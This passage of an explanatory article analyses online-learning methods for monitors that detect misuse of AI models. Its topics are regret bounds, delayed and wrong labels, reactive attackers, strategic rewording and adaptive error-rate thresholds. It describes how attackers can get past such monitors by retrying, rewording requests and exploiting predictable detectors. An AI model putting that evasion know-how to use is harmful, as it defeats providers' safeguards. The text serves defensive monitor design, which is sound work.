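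Because $x$ in the formula depends on the weights, a detector whose weight has become very small has almost no influence on which requests get audited. If it alone recognises the new attacks after a change of tactics, the auditors will rarely check them. The provider can avoid this by ignoring the weights and auditing every request on which any two detectors disagree. In the running example there are at most about 9,000 of these, roughly 8,000 false alarms and up to 1,000 attacks. On every other request all the detectors have the same loss, so a label would not change their relative weights. With 9,000 audits the monitor can therefore do exactly what it would have done with a million labels, and its regret bound against five switches returns to about 203. The provider must run all 16 detectors on every request to know where they disagree, which could cost more than the audits.

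Audits aimed in this way are likely to miss an attack that gets past every detector. Such attacks don't add to regret, but the provider needs to see them to know that it must build a new detector. The full theorem of Castro and colleagues permits auditing none of the requests on which the detectors agree. With the simple formula above, the auditors check about one in 640 of these requests. If the sixth tactic gets past every detector, they have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of its 167 attacks, compared with 81% under random audits of 1% of traffic.

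A provider with 10,000 audits could use 9,000 on disagreements and spread the other 1,000 over the rest of the traffic. Each of the 167 attacks that no detector flags would then have about a one in a thousand chance of being checked, so the provider would have a 15% chance of seeing at least one. Auditing disagreements is far better if at least one detector on the list usually catches the new tactic, but random audits are better, though still slow, if new tactics usually get past the whole list.

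As a middle option, auditors can choose requests that show weaker signs of suspicion. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second. If auditors check 10,000 of the requests that the first stage flags but the whole system allows, that is roughly 18% of such requests. They would see a new tactic after five or six attacks, but only if it raises the first-stage score.

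The provider can also use random audits to estimate how many attacks it is missing, because the audited requests are a fair sample of the traffic. Aimed audits allow this only if every request has some chance of being audited and the provider corrects for the different probabilities. An attack found at a probability of one in 640 then counts as 640 attacks, so a single discovery can change the estimate sharply.

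### When labels arrive late

Labels can arrive long after the request. Reviewers have a backlog, some harm becomes visible only later, and in payments a bank may have to wait for the customer to notice a fraud. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how early regret bounds depended on the longest delay of any label, while later ones used the total delay, which is the number of rounds each label takes to arrive, summed over all labels.

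The difference between a bound based on the longest delay and one based on the total delay matters when delays are uneven. Suppose a monitor handles 10,000 requests a day, and 99% of labels take one day to arrive while 1% take 60 days. The bound based on the longest delay is then about 775 times larger than it would be without delay, and the bound based on the total delay is about 126 times larger.

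Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs*, extend this to every stretch of time. Their leading term for a fixed comparator on a stretch from request $a$ to request $b$ is, up to logarithms and problem constants,

$$\sqrt{(b-a)+d_{[a,b]}},\qquad d_{[a,b]}=\sum_{t=a}^{b}\min\{d_t,\;b-t\}$$

where $d_t$ is the delay of the label for request $t$. The minimum means that only waiting time within the stretch counts. If a label arrives a month after the stretch has ended, the sum includes the wait only up to the end.

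The proof starts from the fact that a late label describes how well an old set of weights did. The label is nearly as useful as a fresh one if the weights have barely changed since, but if they have changed a lot, the learner may overreact, because it keeps receiving evidence of a mistake it has already corrected. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing the weights, proportional to the number of labels still outstanding. They then use a strongly adaptive algorithm for problems with this kind of penalty, built on the same blocks as SAOL.

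With a constant delay of one week, 70,000 labels are outstanding at any time, and on long stretches the leading term is about $\sqrt{70{,}001}$, or 265, times larger than without delay. On one of the six stretches in the running example, it is about 235 times larger. On a stretch shorter than a week, none of the labels arrive before the stretch ends. The total delay is then about half the square of the length, so the leading term is about 0.7 times the length before multiplying by the constants, and the bound is too large to be useful.

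The bound also has a second term, which depends on the largest number of outstanding labels and on the longest delay before the stretch began. Jacobsen and colleagues call this term lower-order, which is true for very long stretches. With a week's delay, however, it is at least of order 70,000, much more than the number of attacks in the example. Jacobsen and colleagues leave open whether the bound has to depend on delays before the stretch.

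Like the earlier bounds, this one is pessimistic mostly because it counts harmless requests. If the provider runs the algorithm only on the roughly 90 requests a day where detectors disagree, a week's delay leaves about 630 labels outstanding instead of 70,000. The leading term is then about 25 times larger than without delay.

No algorithm can avoid the direct effect of the delay, though. For the first week after a change of tactics, every label that arrives describes the old tactic, so 70 attacks using the new one take place before the provider learns about any of them. Over five changes, that makes 350 attacks. If all the detectors miss the new tactic and building another takes a further week, 140 of the 167 attacks in each new stretch take place before the new detector is ready, or 700 of the 1,000 in total. These figures assume that the auditors check every attack. With random audits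 of 1%, the wait for the first audited example adds another ten days on average, and the new detector would usually arrive after the attackers had changed tactics again.

### Wrong labels

Auditors make mistakes, and when attacks are rare, even a low error rate has a large effect. If auditors wrongly label 1% of harmless requests as attacks, 10,000 random audits produce about 100 false attack labels and only ten true ones.

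The regret bounds still hold, but they compare the monitor with the detector that best predicts the auditors' labels, which may not be the one that best recognises attacks. Suppose a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.01. When the auditors wrongly label a harmless request as an attack, every detector that allowed it receives a loss of 1. If they make this error on one harmless request in 101, flagging a harmless request has the same average recorded loss as allowing it, so false alarms no longer count against a detector. Above that rate, the monitor learns to prefer detectors that raise more false alarms. Having a second reviewer check every apparent attack would remove most of these errors with little extra work, since there are only about 110 to recheck.

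The opposite error, missing real attacks, makes changes in tactics harder to see. If auditors recognise only half the attacks they read, randomly auditing 1% of requests reveals one attack in 200 instead of one in 100.

A provider could have a language model label the requests, as some defences against jailbreaks do. This would be quick and cheap enough to cover all traffic, which would solve both missing and late labels. But the labelling model may have the same weaknesses as the detectors. If it misses a new tactic, it labels those attacks as harmless, so the detectors that also miss them have no recorded loss. A detector that catches them is recorded as raising a false alarm each time, and the monitor slowly gives it less weight. Human audits of a random sample would eventually expose the error, but at a rate of 1% they would again take about 100 attacks to find the first example.

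## What if the attacker watches the monitor and reacts?

Even with a correct label for every request, a provider learns only how its other detectors would have handled the requests that arrived. If attackers react to the monitor, they would have sent different requests had the provider been using one of those other detectors.

### Regret on attacks the monitor provoked

Let $\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ be the loss on request $t$ of a monitor that has followed detectors $i_1$ to $i_t$, since a reactive attacker may respond to any of those choices. Standard regret against detector $i$ is the expected value of

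$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_{t-1},i_t)-\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_{t-1},i)\Big)$$

In the second term, the attacker reacts to the monitor's own choices, and detector $i$ replaces the monitor's choice on one request without the attacker noticing. Arora and colleagues call this situation peculiar, because no provider could use detector $i$ for a whole period while attackers kept reacting to the monitor's original choices.

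It also means that a monitor can lower its regret either by reducing its own losses or by increasing the comparator's. If a monitor provokes attacks that no detector catches, it will lose heavily, but every comparator loses just as much on the same attacks, so the monitor's regret stops growing.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret as a remedy. It compares the monitor with what would have happened if the provider had used detector $i$ from the beginning and attackers had reacted to that:

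$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)\right]-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i,\dots,i)$$

Standard regret and policy regret are the same against an oblivious attacker but can differ greatly against a reactive one. Suppose a group tests a provider with a single attack that eight of the 16 detectors catch. If the monitor blocks it, the group goes elsewhere. If the monitor allows it, the group returns with 999 more attacks, none of which any detector catches. Hedge starts with equal weights, so it allows the test with probability one half and misses 500 attacks on average. Its standard regret is only half an attack, because the detectors differ only on the test. Its policy regret is 500, because a provider that used one of the eight detectors that catch the test from the first request would have missed nothing.

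A provider that knew about this group would start with a strict detector, but Arora and colleagues prove that every algorithm is vulnerable to some attacker of this kind. Suppose the algorithm's most likely first choice is detector $y$, which it picks with probability $p$. The attacker causes no loss in the first round. In every later round, it causes a loss of 1 whichever detector is in use if the first choice was $y$, and no loss otherwise. The monitor's expected loss over $T$ rounds is therefore $p(T-1)$, while a provider that had used any other detector throughout would have lost nothing. Policy regret grows in proportion to $T$, even though standard regret is exactly zero. With 16 detectors, $p$ is at least 1/16, so the policy regret over a million requests is about 62,500 or more.

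The attacker in the proof can punish a strict first move as easily as a lenient one. An early refusal might deter one group and lead another to treat the monitor as a challenge, and the provider can't go back and start with leniency instead. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), a paper on games whose state changes with each move, relies on the same first-move argument.

Low policy regret doesn't guarantee low standard regret either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that amounts to the following. A monitor loses 1/2 if it has followed the same detector three times in a row, nothing if it switches after following one detector twice, and 1 if its previous two choices differed. The monitor avoids a loss only by switching, and it then loses 1 on the next round, so no monitor can average less than 1/2. Staying with one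 detector achieves that average and has no policy regret. Its standard regret is still about $T/2$, because switching on any single request would have avoided the loss on that request. A provider that judged the monitor by standard regret would therefore wrongly conclude that it had performed badly.

The same researchers show that the conflict disappears in games where both sides pursue their own payoffs using low-regret learning rules whose choices shift only slightly when the opponent's last few moves change. Hedge-like rules meet this condition. Policy regret then exceeds standard regret by at most a term of order $m\sqrt T$, where $m$ is the number of recent moves considered. These conditions might fit attackers who drift gradually towards whatever has been working, but they don't fit an attacker who finds one working jailbreak and immediately uses it for everything.

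### Attackers with a short memory

The impossibility proof requires an attacker who never forgets the monitor's first decision. Arora and colleagues therefore consider attackers with bounded memory, whose attacks depend only on the monitor's previous $m$ choices. Here $m$ counts requests, including harmless ones from other people.

The provider can learn how attackers respond to a detector only by using it, so the problem is one of bandit feedback. The method is a wrapper around a bandit algorithm such as EXP3:

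1. Draw a detector from the algorithm's current probabilities and follow it for a batch of $\tau$ requests, where $\tau$ is greater than $m$.
2. Give the algorithm the average loss over the batch, as if the batch had been a single round.
3. Let the algorithm update its probabilities, and draw again.

If the original algorithm has a standard regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

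$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

The algorithm treats each of the roughly $T/\tau$ batches as one round, so its regret is multiplied by $\tau$, which gives the first term. The second term comes from the start of each batch, when attackers still remember the previous detector. After $m$ requests they remember only the current one and behave as if the provider had always used it, so the loss measured in each batch is off by at most $m$. The last term covers an incomplete batch at the end.

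Long batches waste fewer requests on old memories but leave the algorithm fewer rounds to learn in. For EXP3 with $N$ detectors, the best balance is a batch of about $(7N\ln N)^{-1/3}\,T^{1/3}$ requests, with a policy regret of at most

$$(m+1)\,(7N\ln N)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus smaller terms. Arora and colleagues extend this to comparators that change detector at most $s$ times, if $s$ is fixed in advance and doesn't grow with $T$. Each change can spoil one batch, which adds $s\tau$ to the general bound. With a version of EXP3 designed for switches, the rate is still $T^{2/3}$, and $7Ns\ln(NT)$ replaces $7N\ln N$.

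In the running example, the batches for a fixed comparator are about 15 requests long, or two minutes of traffic, so the theorem covers only attackers who forget everything older than that. The bound is about $67{,}700(m+1)$ against a fixed comparator and about $210{,}000(m+1)$ against a comparator that switches five times. Both are vacuous with 1,000 attacks.

To learn about attackers with a one-day memory, a provider has to keep each detector in place for much longer than a day. If it keeps each one for a week, it can try only 14 of its 16 detectors in the 100 days, and up to a seventh of each week's evidence reflects reactions to the previous detector. A shorter list of detectors would help, although adding detectors barely raises the regret bounds for oblivious attackers.

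A provider that knows $m$ can leave the first $m$ requests of every batch out of the average. For a related problem with linear losses, this reduces the dependence on memory from $m+1$ to $m^{1/3}$. Arora and colleagues left open whether some other method could beat $T^{2/3}$. According to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, Dekel and others showed in 2014 that none can, apart from logarithmic factors. The 2014 result uses about the simplest attacker with a memory, one who adds a fixed loss whenever the learner changes its choice. For this case, *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) reaches $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$, which is about six times smaller than $T^{2/3}$ at a million requests, ignoring constants.

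### What would shorten an attacker's memory?

An attacker who is banned and opens a new account still knows which requests the monitor refused, so account bans don't enforce forgetting. A ban that does keep a person away violates the theorem's bounded-memory assumption, which rules out lasting influence, because a decision made today then determines whether that person sends anything a year from now. Such a ban may be very good for the provider, but a mistaken one permanently loses a harmless customer.

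Rate limits and identity checks make each attempt harder, so attackers learn less per day, but they still remember what they learn. Some of that knowledge might be lost through turnover if most attackers try for an afternoon, give up and tell nobody. Public forums work against this because newcomers can start with what others have already found.

Retiring a detector for good is more promising, because an attacker's notes on how to get past it become useless. Only what the attacker has learned since the last replacement is still useful. However, a monitor that switches among a fixed list of 16 detectors keeps bringing old ones back, which makes old notes useful again. Retraining a classifier helps only to the extent that attacks on the old version fail against the new one.

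Delaying when attackers learn the monitor's decisions doesn't limit their memory in the sense used here, although *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) treats an adversary who can respond to interventions only after a delay as having limited effective memory. A delayed attacker can't yet see recent decisions but still reacts to old ones, which an attacker with bounded memory would ignore. The delay gives the provider some time before each reaction, but an early mistake can still have permanent consequences. The paper's bound is for standard regret, not policy regret.

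How quickly attackers can notice a change also matters. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (June 2026) defines an adversary that responds to the learner's last $m$ policies (its rules for acting) instead of its individual actions. This adversary is probably closer to a group that pools its results and estimates how often the monitor refuses each kind of request.

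### Predictable monitors

A monitor that combines all its detectors into one fixed decision is as vulnerable as one whose choice of detector the attacker can predict. The attacker sends an attack whenever the monitor would allow a request and something harmless whenever it would block one, so the monitor is wrong every time. The better of the two rules "always block" and "always allow" is wrong at most half the time. If both errors have a loss of 1, the monitor's regret is again at least $T/2$, however it combines its detectors.

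Real attackers seldom gain much from causing false alarms, so this is an extreme case. But they do gain from knowing what the monitor will allow.

Randomising helps only if the provider keeps the draw secret until the attacker has settled on a request, and makes a new one often enough that nobody can infer the draw from past decisions. Attackers can still retry. If detectors with half the total weight catch a particular attack, one attempt succeeds half the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time. The regret bound correctly counts this as about five misses in ten requests, but one miss is enough for a person who needs a dangerous answer only once.

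The provider could reuse one random draw for all similar requests, or for everything from one account. Retrying within that account then achieves nothing, but the attacker faces a fixed detector and can search for its gaps. The batches that limit policy regret have the same weakness. The policy regret bound accounts for this, because a detector that attackers break early in a batch will have poor average performance. Randomising also inconveniences customers, since the monitor may block a harmless question that it allowed the day before, and reviewers find such refusals hard to explain.

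Random draws protect standard regret more than policy regret. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker who runs a copy of EXP3, works out how likely the monitor is to pick each detector, and sets each detector's loss equal to that probability, so the detectors it is most likely to pick do worst. With 16 detectors, the probabilities become equal and the monitor loses about one sixteenth of a point on every request. If the provider had used any one detector throughout, its average loss would have shrunk towards zero.

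### Not knowing how often tactics will change

With full labels, strongly adaptive algorithms don't need to know the number of switches. With bandit feedback, a learner may need to know it, depending on whether the attacker reacts. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, prove that a learner facing a reactive attacker without knowing the number of switches must choose in advance how well to do when nothing changes, and that doing better in that case means a weaker guarantee when the attacker changes tactics.

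If a learner's standard regret against the best single detector is of order $C\sqrt{NT}$, an attacker can force its regret against some sequence with $S$ switches up to the order of

$$\frac{S}{C}\sqrt{NT}$$

unless this exceeds $T$. An existing algorithm achieves $\max\{C,\,S/C\}\sqrt{NT}$ for any chosen $C$, apart from logarithms, so the trade-off is unavoidable. A learner that knows $S$ can have $\sqrt{S}\,\sqrt{NT}$. The table gives the factor in front of $\sqrt{NT}$, which is 4,000 for 16 detectors and a million requests, without constants or logarithms.

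| Setting chosen in advance | No switches | 25 switches | 100 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the true number | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| $C=1$, best if nothing changes | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| $C=5$ | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| $C=10$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a learner is tuned for no switches and 25 occur, its regret therefore grows by a factor of 25 instead of 5. Setting $C=5$ avoids this, but makes regret five times higher than necessary in a year with no switches.

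The attacker in the proof divides time into phases. In each phase, a randomly chosen detector among the first 15 is slightly better than the other 14, and the sixteenth is nearly as good as the best one. The learner has to try the 15 many times to find the best, and the attacker starts a new phase as soon as the learner has tried them about enough times to do so. If the learner keeps searching, it does worse than the sixteenth detector and never gets to use what it finds. If it stops searching, the phase never ends, and it keeps missing a slightly better detector. Telling the learner when each phase ends doesn't help, because it still has to find the new best detector.

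*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) proves a similar result with only two options and no randomness in the losses. The adversary improves the second option while the learner is least likely to try it, much as in the proof that rules out strong adaptivity with bandit feedback. If the learner tries it anyway, the adversary immediately makes it bad again. A slower adversary gives the learner a chance to gain. Real attackers need time to notice that the monitor has changed, agree on another tactic and make it work, so they may well be too slow to cause the worst case.

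For losses that don't react to the learner, research has closed the gap over the past year or so. *Adversarial Bandits Against Arbitrary Strategies* (Kim and Yun, 2025) gives two algorithms that don't need to know $S$. One has regret of order $S^{1/2}N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The other has regret of at most about $S\sqrt{NT}$, and less when its loss estimates vary little. With 16 detectors and a million requests, the first has the better worst-case rate once there are more than about 40 switches. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (Rumi and Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) then reached the best possible rate without knowing $S$ when losses are linear and the learner's choices have no limits.

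*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, September 2026) gives an algorithm for the ordinary bandit problem whose regret is about $\sqrt{(S+1)NT}$ for every number of switches $S$ at once. The algorithm has one cautious main learner and many short-lived ones that look for local improvements. The short-lived learners start with little weight, so they add little regret. Once they have gained enough over the main learner, the main learner doubles its learning rate. With 25 switches, the regret bound is about 5 times the bound with no switches, the same factor as if the number of switches had been specified in advance. The guarantee requires an oblivious attacker, and Marinov and Zimmert's proof shows that no algorithm can extend it to reactive ones.

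A provider that can score all 16 detectors on each labelled request avoids this price, but only for standard regret.

### Attackers who can only disguise a request

Another approach is to assume that attackers react only in limited ways, so that a provider can predict their response to a detector it has not used. In strategic classification, people alter what the classifier sees to get a favourable decision, as loan applicants might open or close credit cards to raise their credit score. With a monitor, people reword a request to get it allowed. The provider knows a graph that connects each request to the versions that would still serve its sender's purpose. Each sender picks a version that the current classifier allows, if there is one.

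The measure is Stackelberg regret, named after games in which one side commits first and the other responds. It compares the learner with the best fixed classifier, assuming everyone would reword their requests in response to that classifier. Like policy regret, it accounts for disguises, but it assumes the same people would arrive in the same order with the same original intentions.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) shows that ordinary methods can fail badly here. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the detectors that have made no errors so far. If one of 16 detectors is perfect, the algorithm normally makes at most four errors. But suppose a harmless question has 16 acceptable phrasings, and each detector allows a different one. A user facing any single detector would find the phrasing it allows and get an answer. Fifteen of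 the 16 detectors block any given phrasing, so the majority blocks them all and the monitor raises a false alarm each time. No detector would have made this error alone, so the algorithm never eliminates any of them and keeps making the same error.

Ahmadi and colleagues repair the algorithm so that it makes at most on the order of $\Delta\ln N$ errors if one rule is perfect, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of rewordings available for any request. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can avoid a dependence on $\Delta$. This is discouraging for language, where a request can have a practically unlimited number of rewordings. A provider with only 16 detectors can more simply use one until it makes an error, then drop it and switch to another. If one of them stays perfect when everybody adapts to it, the provider makes at most 15 errors.

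When no rule is perfect, randomness helps only if the learner draws a classifier and shows it to the person before they reword. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if people know only the odds and choose their wording before the draw, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, because the odds then act like one fixed classifier with gaps that people can aim for. If people see the drawn classifier first, regret can grow more slowly than $T$. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) lowers the bound to the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same rate as Hedge, even if the adversary who chooses the next person reacts to everything so far. In the running example, that is about 1,670 before constants, so the bound is still vacuous.

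This is compatible with the advice to keep the draw secret because the model splits the opponent in two. An adversary chooses who comes next without knowing the draw, and that person then rewords their request after seeing it. The split is natural for loan applications, but in misuse one person often decides both what to ask and how to phrase it, and can come back later if the current classifier is strict.

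Some of these algorithms also learn by occasionally accepting everybody. People then have no reason to disguise anything, so the learner sees their original features. One algorithm by Hutton and colleagues, for the case where one rule is perfect, would do this on about one request in 600 in the running example. If attackers couldn't time their attacks, fewer than two of the 1,000 would arrive at those moments on average. But the model requires the provider to announce these moments in advance, which a real provider could hardly do. The provider might also refuse to create them at all for requests about biological weapons.

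Some versions assume less about how people respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a result that holds even if people don't choose the best disguise, provided that nobody can move their features further than a known distance. To apply this result to a monitor, somebody would still have to measure how far a disguise can move an attack's features.

### Attackers who choose among known targets

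In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources chooses the probability of protecting each target. It publishes these probabilities but keeps secret which targets it will protect on a given day. Attackers then pick the targets that suit them best. Researchers have used such games to schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. For a misuse monitor, the targets might be dangerous subjects, and the probability of protecting each one might be the share of requests on that subject that get a slow, thorough check.

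*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaking as a game in which the defender commits to a reply and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. In this model, a partly helpful refusal avoids immediate failure but prolongs the game. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using security games to think about AI safety more broadly.

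Most earlier models fix how many targets each attacker can hit. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) lets the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one attacks (its intensity) change from round to round. The defender keeps a running average of how often each type has appeared at each intensity, adds random noise to these averages, and calculates the best plan against the result. Without the noise, attackers could predict the next plan from past rounds and repeatedly mislead the defender, and regret could grow in proportion to $T$.

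With at most $C$ attackers per round, $K$ types and at most $F$ targets per attacker, the expected regret is at most

$$4CF\sqrt{K(F+1)\,T}$$

In the running example, we can treat each day as a round with ten attackers, each choosing one target, and the six tactics as six types. The bound is then about 1,390 over 100 days, when the largest possible regret is 2,000, and about 2,770 over 400 days, when the largest possible is 8,000. This is one of the few bounds for reactive attackers that is informative to the provider within a realistic time, but it achieves this by leaving out harmless requests.

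The defender may not see who attacked, only how many attacks each target received. Chen and colleagues prove that regret still grows like $\sqrt T$ if the sequence of attackers is fixed before play begins. Earlier methods for this kind of partial feedback had regret that grew like $T^{2/3}$ or carried extra logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ in this model, even with full information.

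Attackers in security games respond to odds. Responding to odds led to failure in strategic classification, but security games have two layers of chance. The defender draws a plan at random and shows the whole plan to the attackers before they choose targets. Only the day's actual coverage under that plan stays hidden.

The favourable rate requires that the defender know what every type of attacker gains from every target, and that attackers choose the targets with their highest expected gain. A provider might be able to estimate these gains for fraud, where they are in money, but probably not for somebody testing a model out of curiosity. The list of targets is also fixed, so the calculation leaves out any tactic that nobody has thought of.

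Regret also captures only part of an attacker's reaction. In the full-information version, which attackers appear may depend on what the defender did earlier. But regret compares the defender with another plan facing those same attackers, who may choose different targets but can't decide not to attack. In the example of the group that sends one test attack, a plan that would have driven the group away on the first day is still scored as if it faced the other 999 attacks.

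## Can a monitor promise an error rate or a timely alarm instead?

Regret compares a monitor with alternatives that the provider did not use, and these comparisons are hard to interpret once attackers react. A provider might prefer a promise about the monitor itself, such as missing no more than 1% of attacks or raising an alarm soon after attackers change tactics. Statisticians have methods for both kinds of promise that don't require comparing the monitor with alternatives.

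### A threshold that moves after each attack

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. The standard version assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, but it does when attackers change tactics. Gibbs and Candès (2021) dropped this assumption in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* by adjusting the set after every outcome. They tested their method on forecasts of stock market volatility, but it works for any threshold on a score, including a monitor's.

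Suppose a monitor scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. It sets the threshold from the scores of past attacks, so that a fraction $a_t$ of them, called the level, would have got through. After each labelled attack it updates the level:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+g\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $g$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the monitor missed the attack and 0 if it caught it. A miss makes the monitor stricter, and a catch makes it slightly more lenient. With a 1% target, it takes 99 catches to cancel the effect of one miss.

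After $T$ labelled attacks, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

$$\frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+g}{gT}$$

The proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the monitor blocks everything, so it cannot miss an attack and the level must rise. If the level goes above 1, the monitor allows everything, so the level must fall. The level therefore always stays between $-g$ and $1+g$. Each miss more or fewer than the target number moves the level by $g$, so the number of misses can never be far from the target. The proof assumes nothing about the attacks, so it holds even if they react to the monitor. The miss rate is still easy to interpret then, because it describes only what happened.

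With a target and starting level of 1% and a step of 0.01, the gap is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 labelled attacks and at most 1 point after 10,000. In the running example, 1,000 attacks take the full 100 days, even if the provider labels every one. If the provider instead audits a random 1% of traffic, collecting 10,000 labelled attacks would take about 270 years.

Most of those 10 points cover the case where the monitor catches more attacks than it has to. For misses alone, the same proof gives a limit of $\alpha T+(a_1+g)/g$, which is only 12 misses in the first 1,000 attacks. The monitor stays within this limit by blocking harmless requests. If it misses the first two attacks, its level drops below zero, and it then blocks all traffic until another 98 attacks arrive, which takes nearly ten days. A larger step improves the bound but makes the blocking worse. With a step of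 1, the gap after 1,000 attacks is at most 0.2 points, but a single miss shuts down the service for 98 attacks.

Gibbs and Candès argue that their bound is close to the best possible unless the provider has a good starting level. The method also needs labels for missed attacks. If reviewers check only flagged requests, they label only attacks the monitor caught, and the monitor becomes more lenient after each one.

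The same update can limit false alarms instead. Every request then counts as a round, and an error is a harmless request that the monitor flags. Only flagged requests need labels, since an allowed request cannot be a false alarm. With a target and starting level of 0.05% and a step of 0.0001, the monitor raises at most 506 false alarms in a million requests, whatever attackers do. Regret bounds on a weighted total of errors cannot enforce such a limit. But this version does not limit misses, and a wave of harmless requests that resemble attacks would raise the threshold and let more attacks through. A single threshold cannot follow both this rule and the one that limits misses.

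### Meeting the target without being useful

A monitor could miss 1% of attacks on average without reading any requests by blocking everything on a random 99% of occasions and allowing everything on the rest. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove that an all-or-nothing rule of this kind can meet an average target exactly. They propose measuring regret by adding up the gap between the target and the actual chance of an error in each round, so that rounds above the target cannot offset rounds below it. The all-or-nothing rule's regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

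An error rate can also mislead, depending on which requests it covers. In the running example, a monitor that allows everything is wrong on 0.1% of all requests, well within a 1% target, but it misses every attack. A target is therefore informative only if the provider states whether it covers all requests, attacks or harmless requests, and gives both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

Low regret would rule out some useless rules, but it doesn't guarantee the right error rate. The usual loss here is the pinball loss, which increases with the distance between the threshold chosen and the one needed. With a 1% target, the loss is 99 times as large when the threshold is too lenient as when it is too strict by the same amount.

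*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example with a target of 50%, where errors in either direction are penalized equally. To apply it to a monitor, suppose that catching an attack takes a strictness of 0.5 on odd days and 1 on even days, and the monitor uses 0.4 and 0.9. The monitor misses every attack, yet its regret is negative, because it is only 0.1 away from the right setting each day, while the best fixed strictness is 0.25 away on average.

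Swap regret reveals this failure. For each setting the monitor used, it compares the monitor with the best alternative on the days it used that setting. On the days when the monitor used 0.4, a strictness of 0.5 would have caught every attack, so its swap regret is large. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, if the needed thresholds are not too tightly clustered, low swap regret is equivalent to the right error rate at every threshold used. Low ordinary regret is enough only when the data are independent draws from one distribution and the threshold doesn't depend on the request.

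*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) shows that low linearized regret also keeps a monitor's error rate close to its target. Linearized regret is the regret calculated after replacing each loss with a straight line that has the same slope at the monitor's choice. The average of these slopes equals the gap between the actual and target error rates, and low linearized regret keeps that average small. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that, in general, an average slope that goes to zero neither implies low ordinary regret nor follows from it.

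Liu and colleagues use this link to design a betting method that needs no step size. For scores between 0 and 1 and a 1% target, their bound on the gap is about 2.6 percentage points after 1,000 labelled attacks and 0.7 after 10,000. They also tested the method on American Express's share price with a 95% coverage target. It covered 93.2% of outcomes, and its longest run of errors was four days, compared with 15 for an earlier betting method.

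Other researchers derive error rates from regret when the learner sees only part of the outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) designs a loss for which low regret implies the target coverage, even against a reactive adversary. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee that allows a shortfall from the target, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds. With 16 thresholds, the shortfall could be as much as 43 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points after a million.

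### Error rates just after a change

All these guarantees concern an average since the start, so like shifting regret they allow a very bad week. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, address this by combining many threshold-setting learners with different lifetimes, using the coin-betting method of Jun and colleagues. For scores between 0 and 1, their regret in pinball loss on every stretch of $k$ rounds is at most

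$$15\sqrt{k\,(\ln T+1)}$$

If only attacks count as rounds, this bound is about 545 for one of the six stretches of 167 attacks in the running example. The loss on such a stretch can be at most about 165, so the bound is vacuous.

Their guarantee for the error rate itself is weaker. For the basic learner inside their method, the bound on the gap between the error rate and its target shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds, and it contains a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, which is 10,000 for a 1% target. Their proof that the error rate is close to the target on every stretch requires assumptions about how the data are distributed and how much they change.

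The method helped in experiments. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on 4,227 daily time series with a 90% coverage target and measured coverage over the worst 20 consecutive forecasts in each series. With one of the forecasting models, coverage there was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points for a standard method that weights all past data equally. An error of 21 points is still large when the target error rate is only 10%.

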